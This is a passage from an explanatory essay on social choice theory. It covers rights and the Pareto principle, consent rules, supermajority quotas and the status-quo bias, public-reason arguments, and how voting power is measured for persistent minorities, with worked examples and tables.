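Rights can also conflict with each other even without the Pareto principle. Suppose Ann and Bob each have walls in one of two colours. Ann wants hers to match Bob's, and Bob wants his to differ from hers. Whatever the colours are, one of them would prefer to repaint their own walls, so their rights exclude all four combinations. Samet and Schmeidler cite a general result of this kind by the philosopher Allan Gibbard. He also showed that a rule can respect everyone's rights if these cover only preferences that do not depend on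 what others do. Ann's and Bob's preferences about their own reading do not depend on what the other reads, so their rights in that case were consistent.

### Rights as permitted actions

The libertarian philosopher Robert Nozick criticized Sen's account of rights in 1974, and Peter Gärdenfors built a formal model of the rival view in 1981. On that view, rights are like the moves that a game allows each player. Having a right to read a book means that you may read it or leave it alone, not that the group must rank outcomes as you do.

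In the game with the book, Ann prefers to read it and Bob prefers not to, regardless of what the other does. So Ann reads it, Bob doesn't, and neither has violated the other's rights. The case of the walls is no longer a paradox. Ann and Bob may keep repainting, but at any moment each wall is the colour its owner chose.

This is surely closer to the ordinary idea of a right, and it shows that rights don't contradict one another. But Ann and Bob still end up with one outcome when both prefer another. Their rights allow them to agree that Bob will read and Ann won't. Each would then be tempted to cheat, though, and enforcing the agreement would require somebody to check what Bob reads.

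Sen accepts part of the objection. He agrees that his original condition captured the "opportunity aspect" of liberty, whether we can achieve what we would choose in our private lives, but left out the "process aspect", whether we are in charge of our own choices. He thinks both matter, and that attending only to process does not remove the conflict with the Pareto principle. *The impossibility of a Paretian republican?* argues that the philosopher Philip Pettit's republican account of freedom also faces a version of the paradox, because it is formally so similar to Sen's.

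Sen's own solution is to let each claim limit the other, taking account of people's political values as well as their desires. Bob may want Ann to leave the book alone and still believe that his wish should not affect what she reads. If so, their shared preference for "only Bob reads" is a weaker reason for choosing it than it seemed. This is sensible, but it requires knowing why people hold their preferences, which neither a ballot nor a utility number shows.

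### Between "each decides" and majority rule

So far, either one person or the whole group has decided each question. Samet and Schmeidler describe a family of rules that includes both arrangements and those in between. In the published version, *Between liberalism and democracy* (2003), they call these consent rules.

The group has to decide which of its members have some qualification, such as permission to read the book. Everyone votes yes or no on every member, including themselves. A person's vote on themselves stands if at least s people, including that person, vote the same way on them. Otherwise, the opposite view prevails. With n people, the threshold s can be any whole number from 1 to n/2 + 1, so a group of five can choose 1, 2 or 3.

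Here is how five people would decide whether Ann may read:

| Ann's vote | Yes votes among the other four | Threshold 1 | Threshold 2 | Threshold 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 0 | Yes | No | No |
| Yes | 1 | Yes | Yes | No |
| Yes | 2 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| No | 4 | No | Yes | Yes |
| No | 3 | No | No | Yes |
| No | 2 | No | No | No |

At threshold 1 Ann decides for herself. At threshold 2 she needs one ally, whether she wants to read or to be left out. At threshold 3 the majority of the five decides, and her vote counts like any other. One can also think of the thresholds as weights. Ann's vote on her own case counts as five votes at threshold 1, three at threshold 2 and one at threshold 3. The others have one vote each, and the larger total wins.

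The middle of the range is familiar from politics. Samet and Schmeidler point out that people usually can't make themselves candidates for high office on their own, but they need only a fairly small group of supporters rather than a majority.

Every rule in the family satisfies a condition that Samet and Schmeidler call duality. If everyone reverses all their votes, all the results reverse. Their rationale is that a group should classify people the same way whether it asks who is qualified or who is not. For the question about Ann, duality is the neutrality axiom. The table confirms that the rules satisfy it, since the last three rows are the first three with every vote reversed, and every answer changes under each threshold. "Each decides for himself" therefore satisfies the axiom, just as majority rule does.

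Duality and three other conditions characterize the family. An extra yes vote must never make anyone lose the qualification. The result for one person must depend only on the votes about that person. The result must also not depend on people's names, a condition Samet and Schmeidler call symmetry. None of the four conditions refers to rights, but most of the rules that satisfy them give people special weight in deciding whether they themselves qualify.

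That weight is possible because their symmetry condition is weaker than May's anonymity. Under symmetry, Ann and Bob exchange names both as voters and as the people whose reading is in question, so each ballot stays matched with the question about that voter's own reading. Under anonymity, they exchange only their ballots, so that match is lost. When Samet and Schmeidler add anonymity to their conditions, only majority rule satisfies them all in a group with an odd number of members, and no rule does in a group with an even number.

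They get the same outcome by requiring that the rule treat the questions about different people alike. The two readers show why this excludes personal choice. If Ann votes that both may read and Bob votes that neither may, the question about each of them receives a yes from Ann and a no from Bob. A rule that treats the questions alike must then answer them alike, but if each person decides for themselves, Ann may read and Bob may not. Reversing all four votes reverses both answers, so letting each person decide satisfies May's kind of reversal but still violates the extended neutrality axiom.

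### Which questions belong to the group?

Duality gives no reason to prefer one threshold to another. Samet and Schmeidler have to add a principle of self-determination to single out threshold 1, the rule under which each person decides their own membership. Suppose a group votes on who belongs to a nationality. The principle says that once the rule has determined the members, a change in outsiders' opinions about those members should make no difference. Threshold 2 violates this principle because if Ann considers herself a member and only Ed, an outsider, agrees, she loses her membership when Ed changes his mind. Only threshold 1 always satisfies it. But anyone who wants a majority to decide who belongs will reject the principle, because it denies outsiders the influence that majority rule would give them.

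A person's link to a question is not always a reason to give them more say. In a group of six, the highest threshold is 4. At that threshold, the majority of the other five decides and the person's own vote has no effect, which may be the right rule when that person is accused of cheating. Samet and Schmeidler remark that a link between a person and an issue could be the basis of a liability as well as of a right.

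Their model also assumes that each question is about one member, as Ann's reading is about Ann. They regard that link as almost a tautology, but the link between a person and "my apple" as less obvious. Arguments for property rights, such as John Locke's appeal to the labour that people put into things, are attempts to establish the second link. A shop's closing day is harder still, because the shopkeeper can say that it concerns her shop and her neighbours can say that it concerns the quiet of their street. A majority vote of the town and a choice by each shopkeeper both pass the reversal test, so the test cannot settle whose question it is. For that we need an argument about how the decision affects people, and the extended neutrality axiom excludes that information.

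## Does a supermajority rule protect minorities or only the status quo?

The shopkeeper and her neighbours disagree about who should decide which day she closes. Their community can put the matter to a vote but make the vote harder to win, which is the usual remedy for the power of majorities. Under a quota rule, or supermajority rule, a change passes only if a fixed share of voters supports it. Otherwise the default stays in place. Ending a filibuster in the United States Senate takes 60 per cent of the senators, and amending a constitution often takes two thirds of a legislature.

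### Sixty votes lose to thirty-nine

If 99 people all vote on a change in the law and the quota is two thirds, or 66 votes, the change fails with 60 in favor and 39 against. If every voter reverses their vote, it fails again, with 39 in favor and 60 against, which breaks the neutrality axiom.

A two-thirds rule doesn't have to favour the status quo. Dasgupta and Maskin describe one that ranks two options as equal unless at least two thirds of the voters prefer one of them. This rule satisfies the neutrality axiom because it treats both options alike. With 99 voters, for example, a 60–39 split is a tie whichever option is ahead. If one voter then switches to the leading option, the 61–38 split is still a tie, so the rule fails positive responsiveness, as does the rule "unanimity or else a tie".

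In practice, though, a tie usually leaves the default in place. The last column of this table shows the effect:

| Votes for the change, out of 99 | Simple majority | Two-thirds quota | Symmetric two-thirds rule | Symmetric rule, if ties leave the default |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 33 | Default | Default | Default | Default |
| 34 to 49 | Default | Default | Tie | Default |
| 50 to 65 | Change | Default | Tie | Default |
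| 66 to 99 | Change | Change | Change | Change |

The last column is identical to the one for the ordinary quota. To avoid this, the group would have to settle ties without favouring the default, for example by tossing a coin. Or it would need a decision with no default, as when a new club chooses its first president from two candidates and keeps voting until one has two thirds.

Simple majority rule can have a slight bias of the same kind. Electowiki's *Neutrality criterion* points out that legislatures customarily reject a bill when the vote is tied, which favours the status quo. With 100 voters, this custom affects the result only when the vote is 50 to 50. A quota of 67 preserves the status quo at 17 counts, from 50 votes for the change to 66, although opponents of the change never outnumber its supporters at any of them.

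In a footnote to his 1952 paper, May allowed giving up the neutrality axiom to entrench constitutional rights. A supermajority rule can protect them this way only if they are already part of the status quo.

### What a minority gains and what it gives up

Suppose there are n voters and a change needs q votes. Its opponents can then block it with n − q + 1 votes. These two numbers always add up to n + 1, so a quota can make blocking easier only by making change harder to the same extent. Here is what that means for a group of 20 among the 99 voters:

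| Votes needed to pass a change | Votes needed to block it | Allies the 20 need to pass a change | Allies the 20 need to block one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 50 | 30 | 30 |
| 66 | 34 | 46 | 14 |
| 75 | 25 | 55 | 5 |
| 99 | 1 | 79 | 0 |

Under simple majority rule, with a quota of 50, blocking a bad law is as hard as repealing one. Any other quota makes one of these tasks harder. A minority that doesn't know which it will need to do therefore has a reason to prefer majority rule, because it keeps the harder task as easy as possible. A minority that likes the current law should want a high quota.

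The town with two days of rest shows both situations. A two-thirds quota among its 100 people is 67 votes. If the town has no closing law, the 40 Saturday-keepers can block the Sunday law, because its 60 supporters are seven votes short. But if the Sunday law is already in force, the Saturday-keepers need 27 of the 60 Sunday-keepers to help them repeal it, compared with 11 under majority rule. The two cases differ only in the default.

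A quota can also harm a minority by making its votes useless to everyone else. Suppose the 99 voters belong to three groups of 36, 36 and 27, and each group votes as a block. Under majority rule any two groups can pass a law, so either of the larger groups may have to bargain with the smallest. With a quota of 66, the two larger groups can pass a law with their 72 votes, but neither can pass one with the smallest group, because they would have only 63. The smallest group cannot block a law either, because that takes 34 votes. It therefore has no influence under a rule that people often recommend for protecting minorities. With a quota of 75, the same group has a veto, because the two larger groups no longer have enough votes without it.

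### Which minorities use the veto?

In *Counting the Many*, the political theorist Melissa Schwartzberg notes that those who lose under supermajority rules complain of the bias towards the status quo, while those who think a majority has violated their rights hope that such rules will protect them. She considers the bias a real defect of the rules. In a later chapter of the book, "Constitutionalism under Complex Majoritarianism" (Schwartzberg 2014), she accepts that high thresholds for amending a constitution reduce instability, but warns that they can also entrench bad norms.

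A quota also gives a powerful minority the same protection as a weak one. The Hawaii Tribune-Herald's *What if the framers got something critical wrong?* (2023), a column on Schwartzberg's argument, makes this point about nearly all supermajority rules. American history gives it some support. Levitsky and Ziblatt (2025), in *When Should the Majority Rule?*, cite Schwartzberg's observation that limits on majorities have often benefited powerful people, such as slaveholders in the South and, later, defenders of racial segregation there. In these cases, the minority that most needed help wanted new laws, and the limits on majorities helped its opponents.

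This history is a reason not to treat quotas as a general protection for the weak, but some quotas may still be justified. Levitsky and Ziblatt themselves want high barriers to protect basic individual liberties and the democratic process. They suggest that changing constitutional rules on these matters could require two thirds of both chambers or the agreement of two successive parliaments. They want majority rule for ordinary laws, and they object to the filibuster because it lets a party block legislation that threatens nobody's rights.

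Their division makes sense where the existing constitution is fair. Even then, a quota stops only majorities that fall short of it. In 2010 the Hungarian party Fidesz won a supermajority of seats in parliament. According to Levitsky and Ziblatt, the party used this to impose a new constitution, pack the constitutional court and rewrite the campaign and media laws to its opponents' disadvantage. Once a government has done that, a quota for amending the constitution protects those changes from the next government.

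Another argument for protecting minorities is that some of them are powerful. The political scientist Barry Weingast holds that democracies survive by limiting what majorities can do to people who could overthrow the democracy. His example is Chile, where landowners who feared for their property supported the military coup of 1973. Levitsky and Ziblatt reply that this doesn't establish which limits are necessary, and that opponents of wider suffrage in Britain predicted disaster in much the same way. The argument may justify a concession during a dangerous transition, but it has little to do with fairness, since it gives the most protection to the groups that can make the most credible threats.

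Schwartzberg proposes slowing majorities down rather than requiring larger ones. In a 2023 interview with CMC Forum, she said that supermajority rules had blocked constitutional amendments she would have been sorry to see enacted, but also beneficial ones, including the Equal Rights Amendment, which would have banned sex discrimination. She suggested that a slower and more complicated process need not involve a supermajority. She has proposed, for instance, letting a legislature amend the constitution by two majority votes some time apart, followed by ratification.

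In *Melissa Schwartzberg's Counting the Many*, the legal scholar Eric Posner objects that her proposal brings back the bias she criticizes. She accepts that people need some stability to plan their lives, and then arranges majority votes to favour the status quo. May's reversal test supports his objection. If an amendment wins the first vote by 60 to 39 and loses the second by 54 to 45, it fails. If every voter reverses their ballot in both votes, the amendment loses the first vote and fails again.

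Still, the two kinds of bias affect people differently. A group of 50 out of 99 that keeps wanting a change will eventually win both votes, but under a two-thirds quota it may never win. The wait between votes protects a minority against the real danger of a passing mood in the majority, and it only postpones the decision that a stable majority wants.

### Better laws through harder votes

The legal scholar Michael Rappaport defends some supermajority rules by their results. In Law & Liberty's *More on Supermajority Rules*, he accepts that a three-fifths rule for new spending breaks the neutrality axiom. He argues that this shows only that the rule favours one option, which someone should justify. He thinks that democracy itself must be justified by its results, and that an abstract idea of equality is not enough reason to use an inferior system.

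He justifies a higher threshold for spending by arguing that special interests support spending disproportionately, so the threshold offsets their influence. He justifies one for constitutional provisions by arguing that they last a long time and are hard to repeal, so they need to be of higher quality than ordinary laws. He compares this with someone who tends to overeat and makes it harder for himself to decide to eat, which isn't unfair to food.

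This is the right kind of defence for a quota, because the threshold is chosen to correct a specific error that voters are likely to make. It also shows that a quota need not favour the status quo. If new spending requires three fifths but cuts require only a simple majority, the rule favours low spending, whatever the current budget is.

The comparison with overeating is imperfect because the overeater agrees that he eats too much and bears the burden of his own rule. In a legislature, some members think the state spends too much and others too little, and the quota lets the first group impose its view on the second. People who need a programme that doesn't exist yet may suffer most from the restraint. Rappaport would have to show that special interests distort spending decisions more than tax breaks or the refusal to regulate. If they distort all of these equally, a quota for spending alone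 shifts the bias to other decisions.

### Gaus's argument from coercion

The American philosopher Gerald Gaus based his case for quotas on the moral status of law. As a public-reason liberal, he thought the state may coerce people only if every reasonable citizen has sufficient reason to accept the coercion. Ganghof (2012) explains in *Does public reason require supermajoritarian democracy?* that Gaus applied this requirement to each law separately and combined it with a principle of non-coercion, under which anyone who wants to restrict liberty has to justify doing so. If the justification fails, there should be no law on the matter.

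Citizens eliminate most proposals in two steps. They first discard any proposal that all of them think worse than another, then any that even one reasonable citizen thinks worse than having no law. The remaining proposals form the "eligible set". Citizens may disagree about which of these laws is best, but they all prefer any of them to none. In *Justificatory Liberalism* (1996), Gaus gave democracy the job of choosing one law from this set.

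Real voters make mistakes about what belongs in the set. They may pass a law that some citizen could reasonably reject, which Gaus called tyrannical, or they may fail to pass one that everyone has reason to accept. He thought the first mistake was worse because unjustified coercion is wrong, so he wanted procedures that make it hard to pass laws. He admitted that a system biased against all the views of one citizen, Betty, would be unacceptable. But if the system works against Betty only when she advocates legislation, such as a health-care reform, he thought others could give her a good reason for that bias.

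Even if Gaus is right about which mistake is worse, the size of the quota doesn't follow. Suppose a tyrannical law is twice as bad as a missed opportunity. The group should then pass a law only if it is more than two-thirds confident that the law is justified, but it can reach that confidence without a two-thirds vote. If each of 99 voters independently has a 60 per cent chance of judging correctly, and the law was as likely as not to be justified before the vote, a 51 to 48 vote in favour makes it about 77 per cent likely that the law is justified. A 66 to 33 vote would give odds of more than 600,000 to one. Real voters are less independent, since they read the same newspapers and follow the same parties, so a larger margin may be prudent. But the case for a larger margin then rests on facts about voters' errors, as Rappaport's does.

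Ganghof accepts Gaus's basic principles and argues that they lead to majority rule, or to some other procedure that treats the options evenly. If citizens agree on the eligible set, everyone considers each law in it better than no law. The set therefore contains no tyrannical law for a bias against legislation to prevent.

The case is harder when citizens disagree about the set. Here Ganghof asks when the coercion takes place. Legislators who vote on a text haven't yet coerced any citizen, though Gaus's argument treats the passing of a law as if it completed the coercive act. Coercion comes with enforcement and continues as long as officials enforce the law, so an old law needs a justification today as much as a new one does.

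An ordinary quota makes it hard to pass a bill that cuts a tax rate from 80 to 20 per cent, even if everyone agrees that the result will be less coercion. The principle of non-coercion gives no reason to make such a bill hard to pass. Gaus could answer that repealing a law isn't coercive, and exempt repeals from the quota, but the tax bill amends a law, and many amendments coerce some people less and others more. Gaus is right that the people who lose by such an amendment are owed a justification, but so are the people whom the existing law burdens. The quota favours the first group only because the existing law came first.

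Ganghof suggests that Gaus could be consistent by allowing a minority of, say, 35 per cent to veto existing laws as well as new ones. The town's 40 Saturday-keepers could then repeal the Sunday law by themselves. Ganghof doesn't recommend this arrangement, which might be very unstable, but it shows how far the usual quota departs from a general presumption against coercion.

In *The Order of Public Reason* (2011), Gaus no longer started from political equality, and he left the choice among forms of government that reliably protect basic rights to history. He still rejected procedures that are strictly even-handed between imposing a law and not imposing it. The revised theory avoids part of Ganghof's criticism but faces a serious problem. Switzerland did not give women the vote in national elections until 1971. If it already protected basic rights reliably before then, Ganghof argues, the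 theory seems to imply that its regime was sufficiently justified and that the demand for women's suffrage was merely sectarian. A theory with that implication needs to restore some principle of political equality.

### Is "no law" neutral among conceptions of the good?

Gaus's argument privileges "no law" over every proposal, which would be easier to accept if having no law favoured nobody's way of life. In the town, having no law comes close to that, because "each shop chooses" passes Patten's test of equal accommodation. A quota that protects this default also protects liberal neutrality in Patten's sense.

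That result depends on the town not already having a closing law. An ordinary quota protects a century-old Sunday law just as firmly. A rule that really favoured "no law" would require a quota to impose a closing day but only a simple majority to abolish one.

Even then, coercion remains when a particular law is absent. A shopkeeper who opens on Sunday relies on the police to remove trespassers and on the courts to enforce her contracts. The absence of a law can also leave some people harmed. Gaus himself accepted a harm principle, under which a person whose action harms others has to justify remaining free to do it. If a church rings its bells at five in the morning, the neighbours' loss of sleep is a reason for regulation, and the ringers have to answer it. Ganghof points out that once someone has established a harm, Gaus's reasoning supports a bias in favour of regulation.

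One could try to build this into the procedure by voting first on whether there is harm, with a high quota, and then on what to do about it, with a bias towards acting. Ganghof thinks legislators would manipulate the first vote. Those who opposed strict bank regulation, for example, would have a reason to deny that risky banking harms anyone, even if they knew it did.

The definition of harm raises a further problem for liberal neutrality. For Gaus, a setback to someone's interests, such as lost sleep, counts as harm only if it doesn't depend on her belief that the action is wrong or immoral. But suppose a Sunday-keeper believes that the whole town owes God a day of rest and that every open shop is a failure in this shared duty. Her complaint depends on her belief that opening the shops is wrong, so it doesn't count as harm, and she cannot use it to shift the burden of justification. Being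 free to close her own shop doesn't answer her complaint, because she believes the duty belongs to the whole town. Having no law therefore suits people who regard religious observance as private much better than it suits her.

Liberals can defend that difference only by relying on a judgement about justice that she rejects, and they need that judgement even if they call the default "no law".

Ganghof concludes that where reasonable citizens disagree about questions like these, nobody can justify to everyone a departure from political equality, so majority rule prevails. He makes an exception for conditions such as the presence of a structural minority. The 40 Saturday-keepers may be one, if the same 60 people defeat them whenever the town votes on anything connected with religion.

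## What can a persistent minority object to if every vote counts equally?

The 40 Saturday-keepers are a persistent minority if they can expect to lose on issue after issue because their preferences consistently differ from those of the other 60. Each of them has one vote, and under majority rule their proposals need no more support than anyone else's. It isn't obvious what, if anything, they can still object to.

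### Winning three times out of four

In 1969 the political scientist Douglas Rae asked which voting rule a person should choose before knowing which proposals will come up. He assumed that each voter is as likely to support a proposal as to oppose it, whatever the others do, and that people want the result to match their own vote as often as possible. Taylor (1969) proved in *Proof of a theorem on majority rule* that simple majority rule is best under these assumptions.

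With three voters, you lose under majority rule only if both of the others vote against you, which happens 1/4 of the time, so you win 3/4 of the time. If a change needs unanimity instead, you always win when you vote against it, but when you vote for it you win only if both of the others do too, which happens 1/4 of the time. Your chance of winning then averages 5/8.

The table counts the voters who get their way in each of the eight possible profiles:

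| Votes for the change | Number of such profiles | Winners in each, majority rule | Winners in each, unanimity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| 2 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| 1 | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| 0 | 1 | 3 | 3 |

Majority rule produces 18 winners out of a possible 24, and unanimity 15. No rule can do better than majority rule here, whatever the probabilities are, because the larger group wins in every profile. The other half of the argument, that each person has the same chance of being among the winners, depends on Rae's assumption that votes are independent and equally likely to go either way.

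In the town, majority rule also produces as many winners as possible. Each vote on the closing day satisfies the same 60 people out of 100, so residents get their way 60 per cent of the time on average, even though 40 of them never do.

Rae also counted every win as worth the same. In *The (Sub-)Optimality of the Majority Rule*, Schmitz and Tröger (2010) let people differ in how strongly they care about the result. They find that majority rule is still best for everyone in many situations, but other rules can be better for everyone when preferences are correlated. Suppose that whenever three people split two to one, the one in the minority cares four times as much as each of the other two. If nobody knows in advance who that will be, all three can expect to do better under a rule that tosses a coin unless they agree than under majority rule.

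### Majorities that fall apart

Robert Dahl, another American political scientist, argued in the 1950s that a majority in a large democracy is usually an alliance of smaller groups that agree on one question and divide on the next. People who lose one vote can therefore expect to be on the winning side in later ones.

Anthony McGann gives a reason why such alliances break up. Suppose three equal groups vote on how to divide a budget of 90. Two agree to take 45 each and leave the third with nothing. The third group can then offer one of them 50 and keep 40, and these two have the votes to pass the new division. Since the losers can split any majority this way, its members have a reason not to treat them too badly.

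Bargaining can also help people who care strongly about one issue. *Political Equality* (Christiano 1990) describes five people in a train compartment who vote on whether to allow smoking and whether to allow a radio. A and B want the radio and no smoking, C wants smoking and no radio, and D and E want neither. In separate votes, smoking loses by four to one and the radio by three to two. But A, B and C would all rather have both than neither. If A and B vote for smoking in return for C's vote for the radio, both pass by three to two. Christiano notes that such trades let people express how much an issue matters to them, which they can't do with a single vote.

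A minority can only make such a deal if someone in the majority needs its votes. The third group in the budget example could win over a partner because all three groups wanted money and none had a majority alone. The 60 Sunday-keepers have enough votes by themselves. If they vote together on everything, they have nothing to gain from a trade. Group membership then fixes the votes, so the arguments from shifting coalitions fail for the same reason as Rae's.

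Stojanović (2026), in *Direct democratic majority rule as a permanent solution*, doubts that this has to happen. He argues that every community contains many overlapping identities, so members of an ethnic or religious minority will not always lose if citizens vote directly and often on particular questions. He thinks the problem is worst in purely representative systems, where people vote only to elect representatives.

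That is plausible for many issues. Some Saturday-keepers drive and some don't, so a vote on parking may divide the town along different lines. But if the 40 win on parking and lose whenever the vote concerns religion, their record will look balanced even though they keep losing on what matters most to them. Frequent referendums also make vote trades harder to enforce, since nobody can check how a trading partner voted in a secret ballot.

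### Four possible complaints

*Is One More Powerful with Numbers on One's Side?* (Ingham and Kolodny 2023) starts from an extreme case. A jurisdiction has 2,000,001 white voters and 1,000,000 black voters, all with equal votes, and regularly holds a plebiscite on white supremacy. Every white voter votes yes and every black voter votes no, as they have for as long as anyone can remember and will for as long as anyone can foresee. Each black voter clearly has an objection, but it is hard to say exactly what it is.

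A persistent minority can object that it loses every time, which probably matters but can't be a sufficient complaint by itself. A handful of libertarians in a town of socialists may also lose every time, and few people think the town owes them an occasional victory.

Another answer is that the resulting laws are unjust. In this case they are, but they would be equally unjust if the jurisdiction had voted only once or if a dictator had imposed them, so the complaint has little to do with belonging to a persistent minority. It also doesn't cover minorities whose opponents mean well. In *The Constitution of Equality* (2008), Christiano points out that a majority may try to treat a minority properly while the two never agree on what that means. He thinks the minority's position can still be oppressive, because its members never get to live in a world that makes sense to them.

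The complaint may instead concern inferior standing. In *Replies*, Kolodny holds that people have a complaint against inferiority, which involves others having greater power, greater authority or unmerited regard. He discusses equal influence as one natural remedy. But the black voters already have equal votes, so whether this complaint applies depends partly on whether they still have less power.

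As a group, the white voters plainly have more power than the black voters. If all the white voters had voted no, the measure would have failed, but the black voters could not have changed the result even by acting together. It is much harder to show that an individual black voter has less power than an individual white voter. The political theorists Brian Barry and Keith Dowding would call her unlucky rather than less powerful, since having power is different from being likely to get what one wants.

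### How much power does one vote have?

The standard measure of voting power goes back to Lionel Penrose and John Banzhaf. A vote is decisive if changing it would have changed the result. (May's condition of decisiveness is unrelated and concerns the rule.) A voter's Penrose–Banzhaf power is the probability that their vote is decisive if all the others vote independently, with even odds for each option.

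With three voters under majority rule, your vote is decisive when the other two disagree. That happens in two of their four possible combinations of votes, so your power is 1/2. With five voters, your vote is decisive when the other four split evenly. That happens in six of their 16 possible combinations, so your power is 6/16, or 3/8.

These figures are closely related to Rae's. When your vote is decisive, you are certain to win. When it isn't, the other votes settle the result, which matches your vote half the time. Your chance of winning is therefore 1/2 plus half your power, which gives 3/4 for three voters and 11/16 for five. If all three voters must agree to a change, your vote is decisive only when both others vote yes, so your power is 1/4 and your chance of winning is 5/8, as before. The rule that gives people the best chance of winning under Rae's assumptions also gives them the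 most voting power.

In the plebiscite, each vote has a power of about 1 in 2,200, whether the voter is black or white. The measure can't give black and white voters different scores, because it assumes that everyone else votes as if by tossing a coin. A group is a persistent minority because of who votes with whom, and the measure deliberately leaves out all such facts. It describes only the power that the voting rule itself provides.

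Even with those facts added, voters in the two groups have equal power if power means the chance of casting a decisive vote. White supremacy always wins by 1,000,001 votes, so no single ballot from either group can change the result.

### The power of numbers

Arash Abizadeh, a political theorist at McGill University, argues that these measures miss what he calls the power of numbers. If a majority supports whatever you support over a wide range of issues, you have more power than someone for whom this isn't true, even if you have no influence over your allies. In *Counter-Majoritarian Democracy* (2021), he uses this idea to explain the inequality that members of persistent minorities face. He concludes that democratic equality sometimes requires unequal procedures, such as federalism.

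Unlike the standard measure, his account uses information about how society shapes people's votes and gives some credit for votes that help an option win without being decisive. With five voters and equal votes, each vote for the winner scores 1 if three people voted that way, 3/4 if four did and 3/5 if all five did. A losing vote scores 0. These figures equal the chance that a given supporter remains if we remove supporters at random until only the necessary three are left. Abizadeh and Vetta (2021) develop a measure of this kind in *A Recursive Measure of Voting Power that Satisfies Reasonable Postulates* and prove that it meets six sets of requirements from the literature on voting power.

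Partial credit alone doesn't distinguish the two groups of voters in the plebiscite. A white voter who votes yes is one of 2,000,001 on the winning side. If a black voter voted yes, she would be one of 2,000,002, so her vote would earn almost the same score. Either would score zero by voting no. As Ingham and Kolodny point out, this comparison assumes that if one person voted differently, everyone else would still vote as they do.

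Abizadeh's thesis needs a different assumption, that if one person had voted differently, others would have too. In a society where race determines how people vote, one might reason that if a white voter had voted no, something must have turned white voters in general against the measure, so he would still have been on the winning side. By the same reasoning, if a black voter had voted yes, all the other black voters would have voted yes and the white voters would have voted no, so she would still have lost.

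### Which "what if" measures power?

Philosophers call this kind of reasoning backtracking. When we ask what would have happened if someone had acted differently, we suppose that the past events that led to the action were different too. Ingham and Kolodny argue that this is the wrong way to measure power.

In one of their examples, Jones prays for rain on exactly those mornings when the forecast predicts it. On a rainy day when he prayed, we could reason that if he hadn't, the forecast must have been dry, and so it would probably have stayed dry. Backtracking therefore gives Jones power over the weather. In another example, a boss threatens to fire anyone who votes for a union, and nobody does. It would be false to say that a worker has the power, together with her colleagues, to bring in the union. But we could reason that if she had voted for it, the boss would probably never have made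 the threat, and then everyone else would have voted for it too.

They conclude that we should keep the past as it was and change only the vote. We can do this even if a measure of power shouldn't depend on one day's circumstances. We can calculate a voter's power for each set of circumstances that might arise, without backtracking in any of them, and then average the results. If numbers give no extra power in any single case, they give none on average.

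Even with backtracking, Abizadeh's conclusion doesn't always follow. If one white voter voted no, perhaps the most likely reason would be that conversations with a colleague had changed his mind and nobody else's. The other white voters would still vote yes, and he would lose. It seems odd that a black voter's complaint should depend on which history is more likely.

Ingham and Kolodny also give a case in which a member of the minority counts as more powerful than a member of the majority. Of five voters, voter 1 belongs to a minority group and the other four belong to the majority. Voters 4 and 5 always want the opposite of what voter 1 wants. Voters 2 and 3 side with voter 1 with probability p, which is less than a half, and otherwise with voters 4 and 5. If p is 1/5, voter 1 loses four times out of five.

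Suppose voter 1 wants a measure to pass, so that voter 5 wants it to fail. With Abizadeh's partial credit and no backtracking, the expected scores are:

| | Voting yes | Voting no |
|---|---|---|
| Voter 1, who wants yes | 0.20 | 0.68 |
| Voter 5, who wants no | 0.15 | 0.60 |

If voter 1 votes yes, voters 2 and 3 join her a fifth of the time, and then her vote is decisive and scores 1. If she votes no, she is decisive a fifth of the time and otherwise joins a unanimous vote, which scores 3/5. Voter 5 scores lower because he is always one of four when he wins, so his vote is never decisive. Whether yes or no, voter 1's vote therefore scores higher than the same vote by voter 5. The result holds whenever p is greater than 3/23, or about 13 per cent.

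The example shows that a voter who is often in the minority need not have little power. But it is less damaging to Abizadeh than it looks. Voter 1's 0.68 is for a vote against what she wants, and most of it comes from joining a side that would have won without her. If we count only the votes people want to cast, voter 5 scores 0.60 and voter 1 scores 0.20. Ingham and Kolodny could reply that this measures success rather than power, since power concerns everything a person is able to do. That is fair, but it also gives us reason to doubt that a persistent minority wants more power in their sense.

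Their doubts about making this kind of power the basis of political equality are harder to answer. Swing voters have more of it than loyal party voters, and nobody thinks this violates democratic principles. And if three people always vote together because of their shared background, and one starts to think for himself, he ends up with less power than the other two, with or without backtracking. If equality required equal power of this kind, he would have a reason not to think independently.

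Abizadeh wanted to avoid compensating people merely for holding eccentric opinions, so he defined persistent minorities by their position in social structures such as race, language or class. Ingham and Kolodny reply that backtracking applies equally to a party. If a million Bolsheviks follow their leaders' instructions and two million other voters always do the opposite, a Bolshevik who had voted differently would still have lost. A thesis that entitles a racial minority to compensation for its lack of numbers would therefore also entitle the Bolsheviks to compensation.

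### Power without doing anything

Abizadeh and Kolodny also disagree about what social power is. In *The Grammar of Social Power* (2021), Abizadeh defines it as the capacity to bring about outcomes with the assistance of some people and despite the resistance of others, and denies that it is always power over somebody. Kolodny criticises this definition in *Partners and Patients*.

In *Elicitory Structural Power and Agential Power* (2025), Abizadeh goes further, arguing that people can have power over an outcome without doing anything to cause it. He doesn't discuss Ingham and Kolodny's article, but his argument addresses the older charge that members of a majority are merely lucky. In one example, family reasons keep a small business owner from leaving town, while hundreds of similar owners can leave. The government keeps taxes low so that the others will stay. If these businesses came to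 depend on educated workers, all the owners would prefer higher taxes to pay for schools, and the government would raise them. The owner who can't move gets what he wants in both cases, although his preferences don't affect the government's decisions.

Abizadeh counts this as power because the outcome varies with what the owner wants. He contrasts it with clean water from a system that needs no maintenance. You benefit from the water every day, but if you wanted kombucha instead, you would still get water. By this test, a member of a persistent majority has power, since the law changes when that member and others like him change their minds.

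On this argument, the majority's advantage looks like more than luck. But the owner's preferences still change only because the circumstances that shape everyone's preferences change. If he alone came to want higher taxes, taxes would stay low. Someone who accepts Ingham and Kolodny's objection will say that the owners have this power as a group, and that he happens to belong to it. The plebiscite also seems better described in terms of groups. Ingham and Kolodny suggest that unequal power between groups may matter in its own right in societies where those groups have a history of injustice between them.

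### What an equal procedure can answer

Christiano treats anonymity and the neutrality axiom as the two marks of an equal procedure. The neutrality axiom is harder than anonymity to defend as a requirement of equality, because it concerns options, and treating options fairly does not obviously treat people fairly. Christiano considers the objection that a two-thirds rule puts nobody in particular at a disadvantage, since everyone faces the same difficulty in changing the law and some people happen to like it as it is.

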